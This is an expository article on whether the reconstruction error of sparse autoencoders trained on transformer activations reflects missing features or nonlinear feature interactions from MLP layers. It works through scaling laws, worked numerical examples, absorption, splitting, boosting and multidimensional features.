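# Whether the Reconstruction Error of Sparse Autoencoders Reveals Feature Interaction in Transformer MLP Layers

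## What is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, so the method has become a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analysing their internal computation. The sum almost never equals the activation exactly. The reconstruction error is the activation minus the sum. Each token of text has its own error, a vector with as many entries as the activation.

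This error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35 percent in the error. Researchers disagree about whether the error consists of directions that the autoencoder has not found yet or of something that a sum of separate directions cannot express.

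### Three places to train an autoencoder

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to the residual stream. For the Gemma 2 models, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) therefore writes the stream after a block as the sum of the stream before the block, the attention layer's output and the MLP layer's output.

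An MLP layer uses one matrix to turn the incoming vector into a set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and uses a second matrix to turn the result into a vector of the stream's width. In the simplest case, the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and two properties of the input could only add their separate effects. The function allows a hidden unit to stay at zero when either property occurs alone and switch on when both occur together, which is why the debate about the error is largely about MLP layers.

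An autoencoder can take its activations from the MLP's hidden units, the MLP output or the residual stream, and the choice limits what its error can contain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used the 512 hidden units of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Hidden-unit activations come directly from the nonlinear function, so their error can contain whatever combinations that layer has just computed. Earlier layers affect the error only through the hidden units.

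The MLP output is a linear map of the same hidden units. The second matrix can blur or drop combinations but creates no new ones, and the error still concerns a single layer. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained autoencoders on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same for every layer of two Qwen3 models.

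The residual stream is different because it contains the token's initial embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added so far. The error at layer 20 can therefore include contributions from any of the layers up to that point, and these are not labeled by layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the set of hidden units, which saves computation, and partly because they hoped to mitigate what they call cross-layer superposition. Much of the evidence about reconstruction error comes from the residual stream, which makes it harder to connect the error to any particular MLP layer.

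At all three sites, the autoencoder receives only the activation it must reconstruct, not the input from which the MLP layer computed that activation.

### Features, directions and the dictionary

Two hypotheses motivate sparse autoencoders. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents meaningful properties of its input, called features, as directions in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network also represents more features than its activations have dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. This works only if features are sparse, meaning that few occur on any one token. Otherwise, a given vector would not determine which combination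 of features had produced it.

If both hypotheses hold, the natural way to decompose an activation is to look for a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions and use only a few of them at a time. This is called sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder does it approximately, with little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger methods partly because they worried that those methods might recover features the model itself cannot access.

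An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z of n strengths, one for each latent (a latent is one unit of the autoencoder, and it may or may not match a feature of the model):

z = σ(Wx + c)

Here W is a matrix, c a vector of biases, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that remain active:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

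The directions d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary, and b is a constant vector. Each latent makes its own contribution to the sum, whatever the other latents are doing. Training adjusts all of these quantities to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the squared length of the error, S is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them.

Early sparse autoencoders used the ReLU for σ and the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) for S. Because that penalty grows with every strength, training pushes all of them towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead used the JumpReLU rule, which gives each latent its own threshold θ, leaves entries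 above it unchanged and sets entries below it to zero. Their penalty is the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so it has no slope that ordinary training can use, and they estimate the slope of the average loss from entries very close to the threshold.

With these pieces the terms of the debate have exact definitions. The reconstruction error on a token is the vector

e = x − x̂

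L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always outputting the mean. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as a normalised mean squared error, while He and colleagues report its complement, the fraction of variance explained. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. An FVU is hard to interpret without its L0, because reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

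A small example shows the parts at work. Take the activation x = (2, 1, 0.5) and a dictionary of three latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). (A real dictionary would have far more latents than dimensions.) Let the encoder multiply x by these same directions and subtract 0.1 from each result, much as an L1 penalty would encourage. The results are 1.9, 0.9 and −2.1. The ReLU turns the last of them into zero, which leaves two active latents and the reconstruction x̂ = (1.9, 0.9, 0). The error is

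e = (2, 1, 0.5) − (1.9, 0.9, 0) = (0.1, 0.1, 0.5)

and its squared length is 0.27. If the mean activation were zero, x would lie at a squared distance of 5.25 from it, and the ratio for this token alone would be about 0.05.

The entries of 0.1 are introduced error, because the dictionary has the right directions but the encoder has set their strengths too low. A TopK encoder with k = 2 and no bias, or a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold below 1, would return the strengths 2 and 1 and remove this part of the error. No encoder can remove the 0.5, because every direction in this dictionary has a third coordinate of zero.

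### The floor in the scaling law

The debate began with a question about size: how does the error shrink as the dictionary grows? Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths, the largest with 16 million latents, on the residual stream of GPT-4 at a point five sixths of the way through the model. They first expected a plain power law, in which every tenfold widening cuts the error by the same factor. The fit was substantially better with a constant added:

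L = A·n⁻ᵅ + B

L is the normalised error, n is the number of latents, and A, α and B all depend on k, the number of active latents. With the published constants and k = 50, α is about 0.18 and B is about 0.19. At 16 million latents, the formula gives roughly 0.08 for the term that shrinks as n grows. B would then make up more than two thirds of the error, and adding more latents would not reduce B.

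Gao and colleagues were puzzled that the error seemed to level off at a constant above zero as width grew, since an autoencoder of unlimited width can reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggested that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured might be noise. To support this, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar size, so it fell much more slowly on noise. Noise of this kind would bend the curve of error against width, but its contribution would still fall slowly rather than stay constant.

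This result was for one layer of one model. Engels and colleagues took it as their starting point and studied autoencoders for Gemma 2. At two middle layers, the part of the error that no linear map of the activation predicts stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened at fixed sparsity. At other layers, it fell somewhat.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey so far, fitted scaling laws to 844 public autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers had only two dictionary widths, too few to tell a constant error floor from a slow decline, and the floor could be estimated at only six layers. Within each model, the floor at those layers was higher where the activations had a higher intrinsic dimension (more independent ways of varying locally) and a higher curvature (a stronger bend away from any flat approximation).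 Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that six points are thin evidence. Their controlled experiment on 150 synthetic surfaces supports the role of curvature. The autoencoders reconstructed exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly, and on the rest, curvature predicted the error left at the largest width better than intrinsic dimension did. Their explanation is that a sum of a few directions covers a flat patch, and a curved surface bends away from that patch.

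It is still unclear whether reconstruction error has a strict floor, and Zaher and colleagues leave the question open for real models. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely in all directions, although it would be useless for interpretation. The constant B is therefore best read as describing only the widths trained so far. Some of the flattening may also come from training length, since the widest public Gemma dictionaries are the furthest from having finished training.

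### Two accounts of what the error contains

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) mentions two reasons why sparse autoencoders may miss structure in activations. There may be an extraordinary number of very rare features, or the autoencoder's design may rest on wrong assumptions about how models represent things. For example, the design might wrongly assume that features are not curved or that they do not interact. The second assumption is the one that bears on MLP layers.

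According to the missing-feature account, the error consists of features that a larger or better dictionary would contain. Michaud and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which every feature is a single direction, either present or absent, and the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to i⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾. The best autoencoder with N latents then has one for each of the N most common features. The reconstruction error comes entirely from the rarer features, whose total weight shrinks as N⁻ᵅ, the kind of power law that real autoencoders follow. In the numerical example, the leftover 0.5 would be the strength of a third feature with the direction (0, 0, 1), which is too rare for such a small dictionary to include. A wider dictionary would add this direction and eliminate the error.

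According to the interaction account, the error consists of nonlinear combinations of features that earlier layers computed and left in the activation. Claflin (2025) proposes this as a "dual encoding" hypothesis in *Feature Integration Spaces*, with the same activation carrying both the identity of the concepts present and the results of combining them. In Claflin's example, "surprise" with "birthday" produces joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" produces anxiety. Engels and colleagues more cautiously raise a related possibility, that part of the error persists because it consists of nonlinear transformations of linear features, which autoencoders may never be able to learn. The interaction account can also explain the leftover 0.5. If the two features have strengths 2 and 1, and a hidden unit in an earlier MLP layer adds them, subtracts 2.5 and applies the ReLU, the result is max(0, 2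 + 1 − 2.5) = 0.5. It would be zero if either feature were absent, a pattern that no sum of separate contributions from each feature can produce.

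## What would a feature interaction look like in the error?

The hidden unit that switches on only when two features occur together has a simple exact form. Let a and b stand for two features, each either absent (0) or present (1). A unit that adds them, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU has the value

ReLU(a + b − 1)

The unit's output, ReLU(a + b − 1), is 1 when both features are present. In the other three cases the sum is 0 or −1, so the ReLU returns 0. The unit therefore computes the product ab, which is the logical AND when each feature is either 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) starts from this identity in its theory of how networks compute with more features than neurons. The layer's second matrix writes the unit's value into the residual stream along a fixed direction.

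Without the subtraction, the unit computes ReLU(a + b), which takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. This is ordinary addition, because the sum is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A nonlinear function therefore doesn't guarantee an interaction, and detecting one requires a measure that distinguishes the two units.

### The second difference

Let f(a, b) be the output of an MLP layer for given values of a and b, with everything else about the token held fixed. The interaction of a and b through the layer is the second difference

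Δ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

that is, the output with both features, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For ReLU(a + b − 1) this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for ReLU(a + b) it gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. It can also be negative. The unit ReLU(a − b) switches on when a occurs without b, and its second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, because b cancels the effect of a.

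For features that are 0 or 1, any function of the pair has the form

f(a, b) = f(0, 0) + a·[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + b·[f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] + ab·Δ

as substituting the four cases confirms. The first three terms are a constant and two separate effects. Whatever else the layer does with the pair must be the product ab multiplied by Δ, which is a vector when f is the whole output of the layer. An AND unit is therefore a fair model of interactions between two such features in general, including suppression.

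In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use the same alternating sum and extend it to groups of three or more. For a pair, they also specify which other features are present, since these can change the interaction. Suppose a third feature c feeds the AND unit, so that it computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1). When c is absent, the interaction of a and b is 1. When c is present, the outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is zero, because c alone brings the unit to its threshold. Ma and colleagues therefore average the pair's alternating sum over many combinations of other features. They also prove that if the computation is affine (a linear map plus a constant), the features' separate effects fully account for their joint effect.

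Ma and colleagues measured interactions in the layers after an autoencoder. On each prompt, they kept or removed the contributions of the 16 most active latents in different combinations and recorded how a score for the model's behaviour changed. The latents' separate effects explained most of the variation in many of the 57 settings, but not all of it in any setting. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2 percent. The reconstruction error was held fixed throughout, so these results are evidence that later layers combine latents, usually mildly, but not about what the error contains. The interaction account requires the combining to happen before the autoencoder.

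### A worked example

The example below is an illustration, not an experiment, and its figures come from arithmetic on the stated probabilities rather than from any source. Let a and b be independent, each present on 10 percent of tokens. The residual stream going into an MLP layer is a e₁ + b e₂, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular directions of length 1. One unit in the layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and writes the result along e₃. After the layer, the activation is

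x = a e₁ + b e₂ + ab e₃

Both features occur together on 1 percent of tokens, so the mean squared length of x is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned both features perfectly, with two latents whose directions are e₁ and e₂ and whose strengths are exactly a and b. Its reconstruction is a e₁ + b e₂, and the error is ab e₃. The error's mean squared length is 0.01, which is 4.8 percent of the activation's mean squared length. The FVU is slightly higher, at 5.3 percent, because the variance is only 0.1899. The error is zero on 99 percent of tokens, and on the remaining 1 percent it accounts for a third of the activation's squared length.

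How well can this error be predicted, and from what? A linear map of the activation recovers it completely, since it only has to keep the third coordinate of x and discard the other two. A linear map of the latents does much worse. The best one predicts

0.1a + 0.1b − 0.01

for the product ab. When both features are present, it predicts 0.19 instead of 1. It explains 0.0018 of a variance of 0.0099, or 18 percent. If each feature occurs with probability p, the share is 2p/(1 + p), which falls to about 2 percent for features that occur on 1 percent of tokens. The product of the two latents, by contrast, equals ab and explains everything.

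Now suppose that no layer combines a and b, and that e₃ instead carries a feature c that is independent of both and present on 1 percent of tokens. The same autoencoder leaves the error c e₃, which has the same direction, frequency and mean squared length as the earlier error. A linear map of the activation again recovers the error completely, but neither the latents nor their products carry any information about c.

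| Share of the error's variance explained by | Interaction, ab e₃ | Independent missing feature, c e₃ |
|---|---|---|
| a linear map of the activation | 100% | 100% |
| a linear map of the latents | 18% | 0% |
| the product of the latents | 100% | 0% |

Training would move the autoencoder's directions away from e₁ and e₂. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained autoencoders with a single latent on activations built from two known features. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent's direction tilted towards the second, because representing both imperfectly reduced the squared error. When the features were independent, the latent's direction contained none of the second feature, which appeared only in the decoder's constant vector, scaled by its probability of occurring.

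The product ab occurs only when both a and b do, so the same pull applies in the example. With the strengths held at a and b, the decoder with the least squared error uses the directions e₁ + 0.1e₃ and e₂ + 0.1e₃ and the constant −0.01e₃. The 18 percent then moves from the error into the dictionary. The remaining error is (a − 0.1)(b − 0.1)e₃. No linear map of the latents predicts any of it, but a linear map of the activation still recovers it fully. With an independent c in place of ab, the directions stay at e₁ and e₂, and only the constant changes, to 0.01e₃. So an interaction can slightly distort the dictionary as well as leave an error.

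### Two meanings of "nonlinear"

The interaction in the example is nonlinear in the latents but linear in the activation, and published tests of the error do not all use the same property. Engels and colleagues call error nonlinear when no linear map of the activation x predicts it. Claflin predicted the error from the latents, using a linear part and their pairwise products. The error ab e₃ is entirely linear by Engels and colleagues' definition but mostly nonlinear by Claflin's.

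The reason is that the MLP layer has already carried out the nonlinear step. Before the layer, the stream was a e₁ + b e₂, which contains the same information as the two latents, and the best linear prediction of ab from it explained 18 percent. The layer's unit turned the product into a separate coordinate, which a linear map can read directly. An autoencoder trained after the layer therefore receives the product as well as a and b. The linear share of the error that Engels and colleagues measured, between 15 and 72 percent depending on the autoencoder, is thus compatible with either account.

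Whether a feature counts as readable also depends on the standard. Hänni and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which some threshold on a linear readout separates tokens with the feature from tokens without it, from a strong sense, in which the readout is within a small error ε of the feature's value on every token. The conjunction satisfies the weak sense even before the MLP layer, since a + b exceeds 1.5 only when both features are present, but it satisfies the strong sense only after the layer. A classifier that detects "a and b" in an activation therefore does not show that any layer has computed the conjunction, because the classifier's own threshold may be what computes it.

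A perfect fit from the product of the latents does not show that the MLP layer combined the features either. Some features of text occur exactly when two others do, and attention could bring such a feature in from another token without any MLP layer combining the other two. The statistics of the activations would still match those of ab e₃. The second difference avoids this problem because it is computed from the layer's outputs with a and b switched on and off and everything else held fixed. Measuring it in a real model requires changing the layer's input.

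### An interaction can itself be a feature

Adding a third latent with the direction e₃ to the worked example removes the error. For reconstruction, ab is just another direction that occurs on 1 percent of tokens, as c was. The interaction account is right about where this error comes from, since an earlier MLP layer produced it by combining a and b, but the missing-feature account is also right, since a wider dictionary would contain ab. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary decoder can either give a compound such as "Starbucks" its own latent or represent the parts and lose the difference between the compound and a mere co-occurrence. Claflin also accepts that much larger autoencoders might learn some of what his pairwise model recovers.

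Sparsity can favour the latent for the compound, and can even change what the other two latents mean. Three latents with the directions e₁, e₂ and e₃ reconstruct x perfectly at an average L0 of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21. Another set of three does equally well:

- a latent for "a without b", with the direction e₁, on 9 percent of tokens
- a latent for "b without a", with the direction e₂, on 9 percent of tokens
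- a latent for "both", with a direction along e₁ + e₂ + e₃, on 1 percent of tokens

An ordinary encoder can compute these, since ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 1 only when a occurs alone. The average L0 is 0.19, lower than both the 0.21 of the first set and the 0.20 of the original two-latent autoencoder, which left an error. A penalty on active latents therefore favors a dictionary in which the error is gone, no latent stands for a or for b, and the computation that joined them is no longer visible. This reduction in L0 depends on features being either on or off. If the strengths of a and b varied independently, one fixed direction could not match every ratio between them.

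Alternatives that never occur together may also be easier to learn. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. It treats a general feature such as "blue" as a positive combination of specific ones such as "blue circle" and "blue square". Similarly, in the second set above, "a without b" and "both" are the specific features, and a is their sum.

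Widening the dictionary may worsen the merging before reducing it. Chanin and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to activate whenever a latent for a more specific one is active, and say it becomes more severe in wider autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, expect the general feature to return once the dictionary is wide enough. They imagine someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves words at first, but a tree on its own then needs an awkward description, so a larger vocabulary does better with "sidewalk" and "tree". They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two text-embedding models. For some features, such as texts that begin with the letter "a", detection of the general feature got worse as the dictionary widened,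 then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that tight sparsity was the main cause, at least in these models.

Peng and colleagues' proof that the decomposition is unique does not cover conjunctions. It assumes that features occur in every combination up to a certain size, but the conjunction ab is always present when a and b are both present. Their extension to hierarchies covers general features that each have their own special cases, whereas a conjunction is a special case of two general features at once. The theory also assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, which is the point in dispute.

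### When the accounts still differ

If one interaction can be learned as one feature, the accounts can come apart over number. With 50,000 features there are about 1.25 billion pairs. Suppose that each feature occurs independently on 0.1 percent of tokens, so that 50 are present on an average token. Any given pair then occurs together about once in a million tokens, but some 1,250 pairs are present on an average token. Now let every pair add a vector in its own random direction, one tenth as long as the vector of a feature. The features contribute 50 to the mean squared length and the pairs contribute 1,250 × 0.01 = 12.5, or 20 percent of the total. (This is again plain arithmetic, with assumptions chosen for simplicity.)

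In principle, each of these vectors is a missing feature. But a dictionary of 34 million latents, the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, could represent less than 3 percent of the pairs, even if it used no latents for individual features. It would also need over a thousand more active latents per token. Much of the error would therefore remain after any realistic increase in dictionary size. If the output for each pair follows a rule based on its two members, that rule could still describe the error.

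There is reason to expect one. An MLP layer has far too few weights to store a billion unrelated directions. It also has too few hidden units to give each pair its own. *Compressed Computation* (2025) makes this point about computing the AND of every pair in a single layer, and notes that sparse inputs let the layer reuse weights for unrelated pairs. Hänni and colleagues show how to do this by connecting each unit to a random subset of the features and subtracting 1, so the unit switches on when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a and b, they average all the units connected to both. Other pairs also switch on some of these units, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are present at once. When the features share dimensions, the number of units needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic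 factors.

Such a construction would spread each interaction over many units and mix it with others. There is little evidence that language models use one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the proofs concern very large numbers of features. In the version where each feature has its own input, one of the factors ignored above is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that sufficiently wide layers with random, untrained weights make the ANDs readable. Finding a conjunction in a layer's hidden units is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it or uses it.

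Overlapping directions can also let a nonlinear decoder recover features that a linear map cannot, even when the features are independent. In the simplest case in the survey by Shi and colleagues, two independent features lie in opposite directions on one axis, so the activation is the first minus the second. No linear map explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A ReLU decoder recovers both well when they are rare, and fails only when they occur together and cancel out.

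The same can happen in the worked example. Let the independent feature c share the axis of the interaction but point the other way:

x = a e₁ + b e₂ + (ab − c) e₃

If the autoencoder has a third latent for c, with direction −e₃, the error is e₃ when a and b are both present without c, and zero otherwise. By arithmetic similar to before, the best linear map of the activation explains only about 55 percent of the error, because the third coordinate also responds to c. The product of the latents for a and b still explains 99 percent. If an independent feature as rare as ab replaced ab on the third axis, the linear map would explain about 50 percent of the error and the product would explain none.

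Overlap produces error that is nonlinear in the activation whether or not any features interact, and only the product of the latents distinguishes the two cases. It is unclear how much of this overlap real activations contain. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that nonlinear decoding can recover more than linear decoding can when features are stored as directions. It also shows that a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its neurons even under linear decoding, so crowding alone does not necessarily make a linear map fail.

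Some interactions produce no reconstruction error. If the unit in the worked example writes its result along −e₁ instead of e₃, the activation becomes (a − ab)e₁ + b e₂. This is a strong interaction, because b erases a when both are present, and the second difference is −e₁. The two-latent autoencoder still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but its first latent now means "a without b". A small error is therefore poor evidence that the layers before the autoencoder did not combine features.

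## What leaves error behind when no features interact?

An autoencoder can leave error even when no features interact. Suppose every activation is a plain sum of features and no earlier layer has combined any of them. A trained autoencoder would still miss part of the activation, because some features are too rare for the dictionary to learn, some need more than one direction to represent them, and some overlap so much that the encoder cannot separate them. Several of these faults leave error that resembles the error from an interaction.

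### Rare features

The most direct evidence for missing features comes from searching sparse autoencoders for concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet can recall facts about. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent autoencoder had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

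Frequency largely determined which concepts got a latent. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the training data. At all three dictionary sizes, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still activate on a large sample of text). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, which puts its threshold near one in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

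A rare feature missing from the dictionary causes an error in one fixed direction on the few tokens where the feature is active, and no error on the others. Widening the dictionary removes this error, but slowly. The largest of these dictionaries was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 12 times as many live latents.

Rare features could account for the whole error, but there would have to be a great many of them. As a rough estimate, if 300 latents of equal strength explained 65 percent of the variance, explaining the other 35 percent would take about 160 more features on every token. If each of those occurred once in 12 million tokens, there would have to be about two billion in total. A survey of features for boroughs and elements is not enough to establish that so many exist.

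A rare feature missing from the dictionary can also look like an interaction. Templeton and colleagues point out that general latents can jointly identify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. If the dictionary lacks the model's direction for the city, the product of these two latents would predict the error, even if the model detected the city from its name without combining the two features.

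### New latents and finer versions of old ones

Widening a dictionary fills gaps and also splits existing latents into several, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby match in the smallest.

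Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, separated the two effects. They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the direction in a smaller one with the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They classed latents with a similarity of at most 0.7 as novel, and the rest as reconstructions of something the smaller dictionary already had. About 35 percent were novel overall. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

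They then inserted each latent from the dictionary of 1,536 into the dictionary of 768, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the error. Of the other 879, 598 increased it, because the smaller autoencoder already represented their information and the reconstruction now included it twice. Inserting all the novel latents together cut the squared error by almost 10 percent. The full dictionary of 1,536, trained in the ordinary way, had 18 percent less error than the smaller one.

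Having a latent for a feature does not guarantee a good reconstruction. One novel latent, present in the larger autoencoder but not the smaller one, responded to the phrase "make sure". On the tokens where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, and the larger autoencoder's was still 0.29 higher. Across the whole range of sizes, widening the autoencoder 128-fold cut the error from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling contributed only about 5 percent.

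Bussmann and Leask also combined novel latents from several dictionaries and retrained the decoder. A stitched autoencoder with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than an ordinary one with 98,304. But stitching also raises L0. A stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary one of similar size, so better coverage cannot explain all of the reduction in error.

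Feature splitting leaves error because a small dictionary puts a single latent near the average of a family of related features. In GPT-2, one weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 lay close to the mean of the separate latents for individual days in the dictionary of 49,152. For Monday, the small autoencoder therefore leaves the difference between Monday's direction and the average as error. A wider dictionary removes this error, but in a small one it can be mistaken for an interaction, because multiplying the weekday latent by any latent correlated with the particular day would help predict it.

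### Training on the error itself

If the error consists of missing features, a new autoencoder trained on the error should find them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) did this repeatedly, a procedure known as boosting. They trained one autoencoder on the activations, then trained seven more of the same design, each on the error remaining after the previous ones. They added the outputs of all eight. For comparison, they trained a single autoencoder with as many latents as the eight combined, aiming for the same L0 as the boosted set.

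| Residual stream of | Variance explained by one autoencoder | By an expanded autoencoder | By eight boosted autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 87.5% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.5% |

In Gemma 2 2B, boosting left about a tenth as much variance unexplained as expanding the autoencoder did. There was also some evidence that the added latents were meaningful. Automated interpretability scores for the boosted sets matched or exceeded those for the expanded autoencoders, and the later autoencoders tended to learn more specific concepts. In Pythia-160M, for instance, Gadgil and colleagues describe a latent for programming words in the first autoencoder and one for terms such as "syntax error" and "Java" in the last.

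These results count against the idea that sparse autoencoders cannot reconstruct what is in the error, but they are weaker evidence about where the error came from. In a sequence of eight autoencoders, later ones can correct earlier ones, so some of the gain may come from repairing wrong strengths on features that the first had already learned, which is a form of introduced error. Boosting would also reduce error from an interaction such as ab e₃ in the previous section's worked example, because a second autoencoder could learn it as one more latent. Engels and colleagues ran a more selective version, training separate autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear error.

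### Absorption

The absorption mentioned in the previous section can occur when one feature always comes with another. For example, the features "begins with e" and "is the word elephant" might have perpendicular directions p and q, so that every token for "elephant" contains p + q. A dictionary with separate latents for p and q needs both to be active on that token. If the elephant latent points along p + q instead, the letter latent can stay off. Training for sparsity favours this arrangement because it uses one fewer active latent and leaves no error.

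In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured absorption with a benchmark of first-letter features. The average absorbed fraction was 37 percent for a standard autoencoder on GPT-2 small and 24 percent for one on Mistral-7B.

Absorption leaves an error only when the two strengths vary separately. Suppose the letter feature has strength 1.5 on some token and the elephant feature has strength 1. The closest multiple of p + q is 1.25(p + q), which leaves the error 0.25p − 0.25q, or about 4 percent of the activation's squared length. Widening the autoencoder does not reliably reduce this error, since absorption tends to worsen with width. The error also appears only when both features are present, so anyone comparing it with features labelled in the text might infer that the two features interact. They would not infer this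 from the product of the two latents, because the letter latent is zero on every elephant token.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features do not fit on a single direction. Days of the week are the usual example: models can arrange them around a circle, so a day's position takes two numbers. Dalili and Mahdavi ask how many single directions an autoencoder needs to represent such a feature. Let d be the feature's number of dimensions, t its strength, ε the largest error allowed, and k the number of latents that may be active for it at once. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents N satisfies

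N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C is a constant that does not depend on t or ε. The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a patch of the sphere of radius t in its d dimensions.

When only one latent is active for each point on a circle, each latent covers only the points near its own direction, because ordinary latents cannot have negative strengths. With N evenly spaced latents, the worst point lies at an angle of π/N from the nearest latent, and the error there is t·sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 10 percent of t takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1 percent takes 315. For a three-dimensional feature, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many latents.

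The bound alone does not force splitting, however. If k is at least d, latents along the feature's own axes can represent it exactly, and real autoencoders have dozens of latents active on each token. With non-negative strengths, a circle needs four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, and at most two are active at once. Why, then, would training settle on one latent per point?

Dalili and Mahdavi attribute the error that remains without feature interaction to the L1 penalty. For a point on the circle halfway between the axes, two axis latents have strengths that add up to 1.41t, while one latent aimed directly at the point has strength t and so incurs a lower penalty. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If it lowers each by λ, the axis latents leave an error of length 1.41λ, compared with λ for the direct latent. Adding the direct latent therefore lowers the loss, and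 the same reasoning applies to the remaining gaps. For a feature spread evenly over its sphere, they prove that a dictionary containing just the axes is not a minimum of the loss. They argue less formally that training continues until the number of latents is of order (t/λ)^(d−1).

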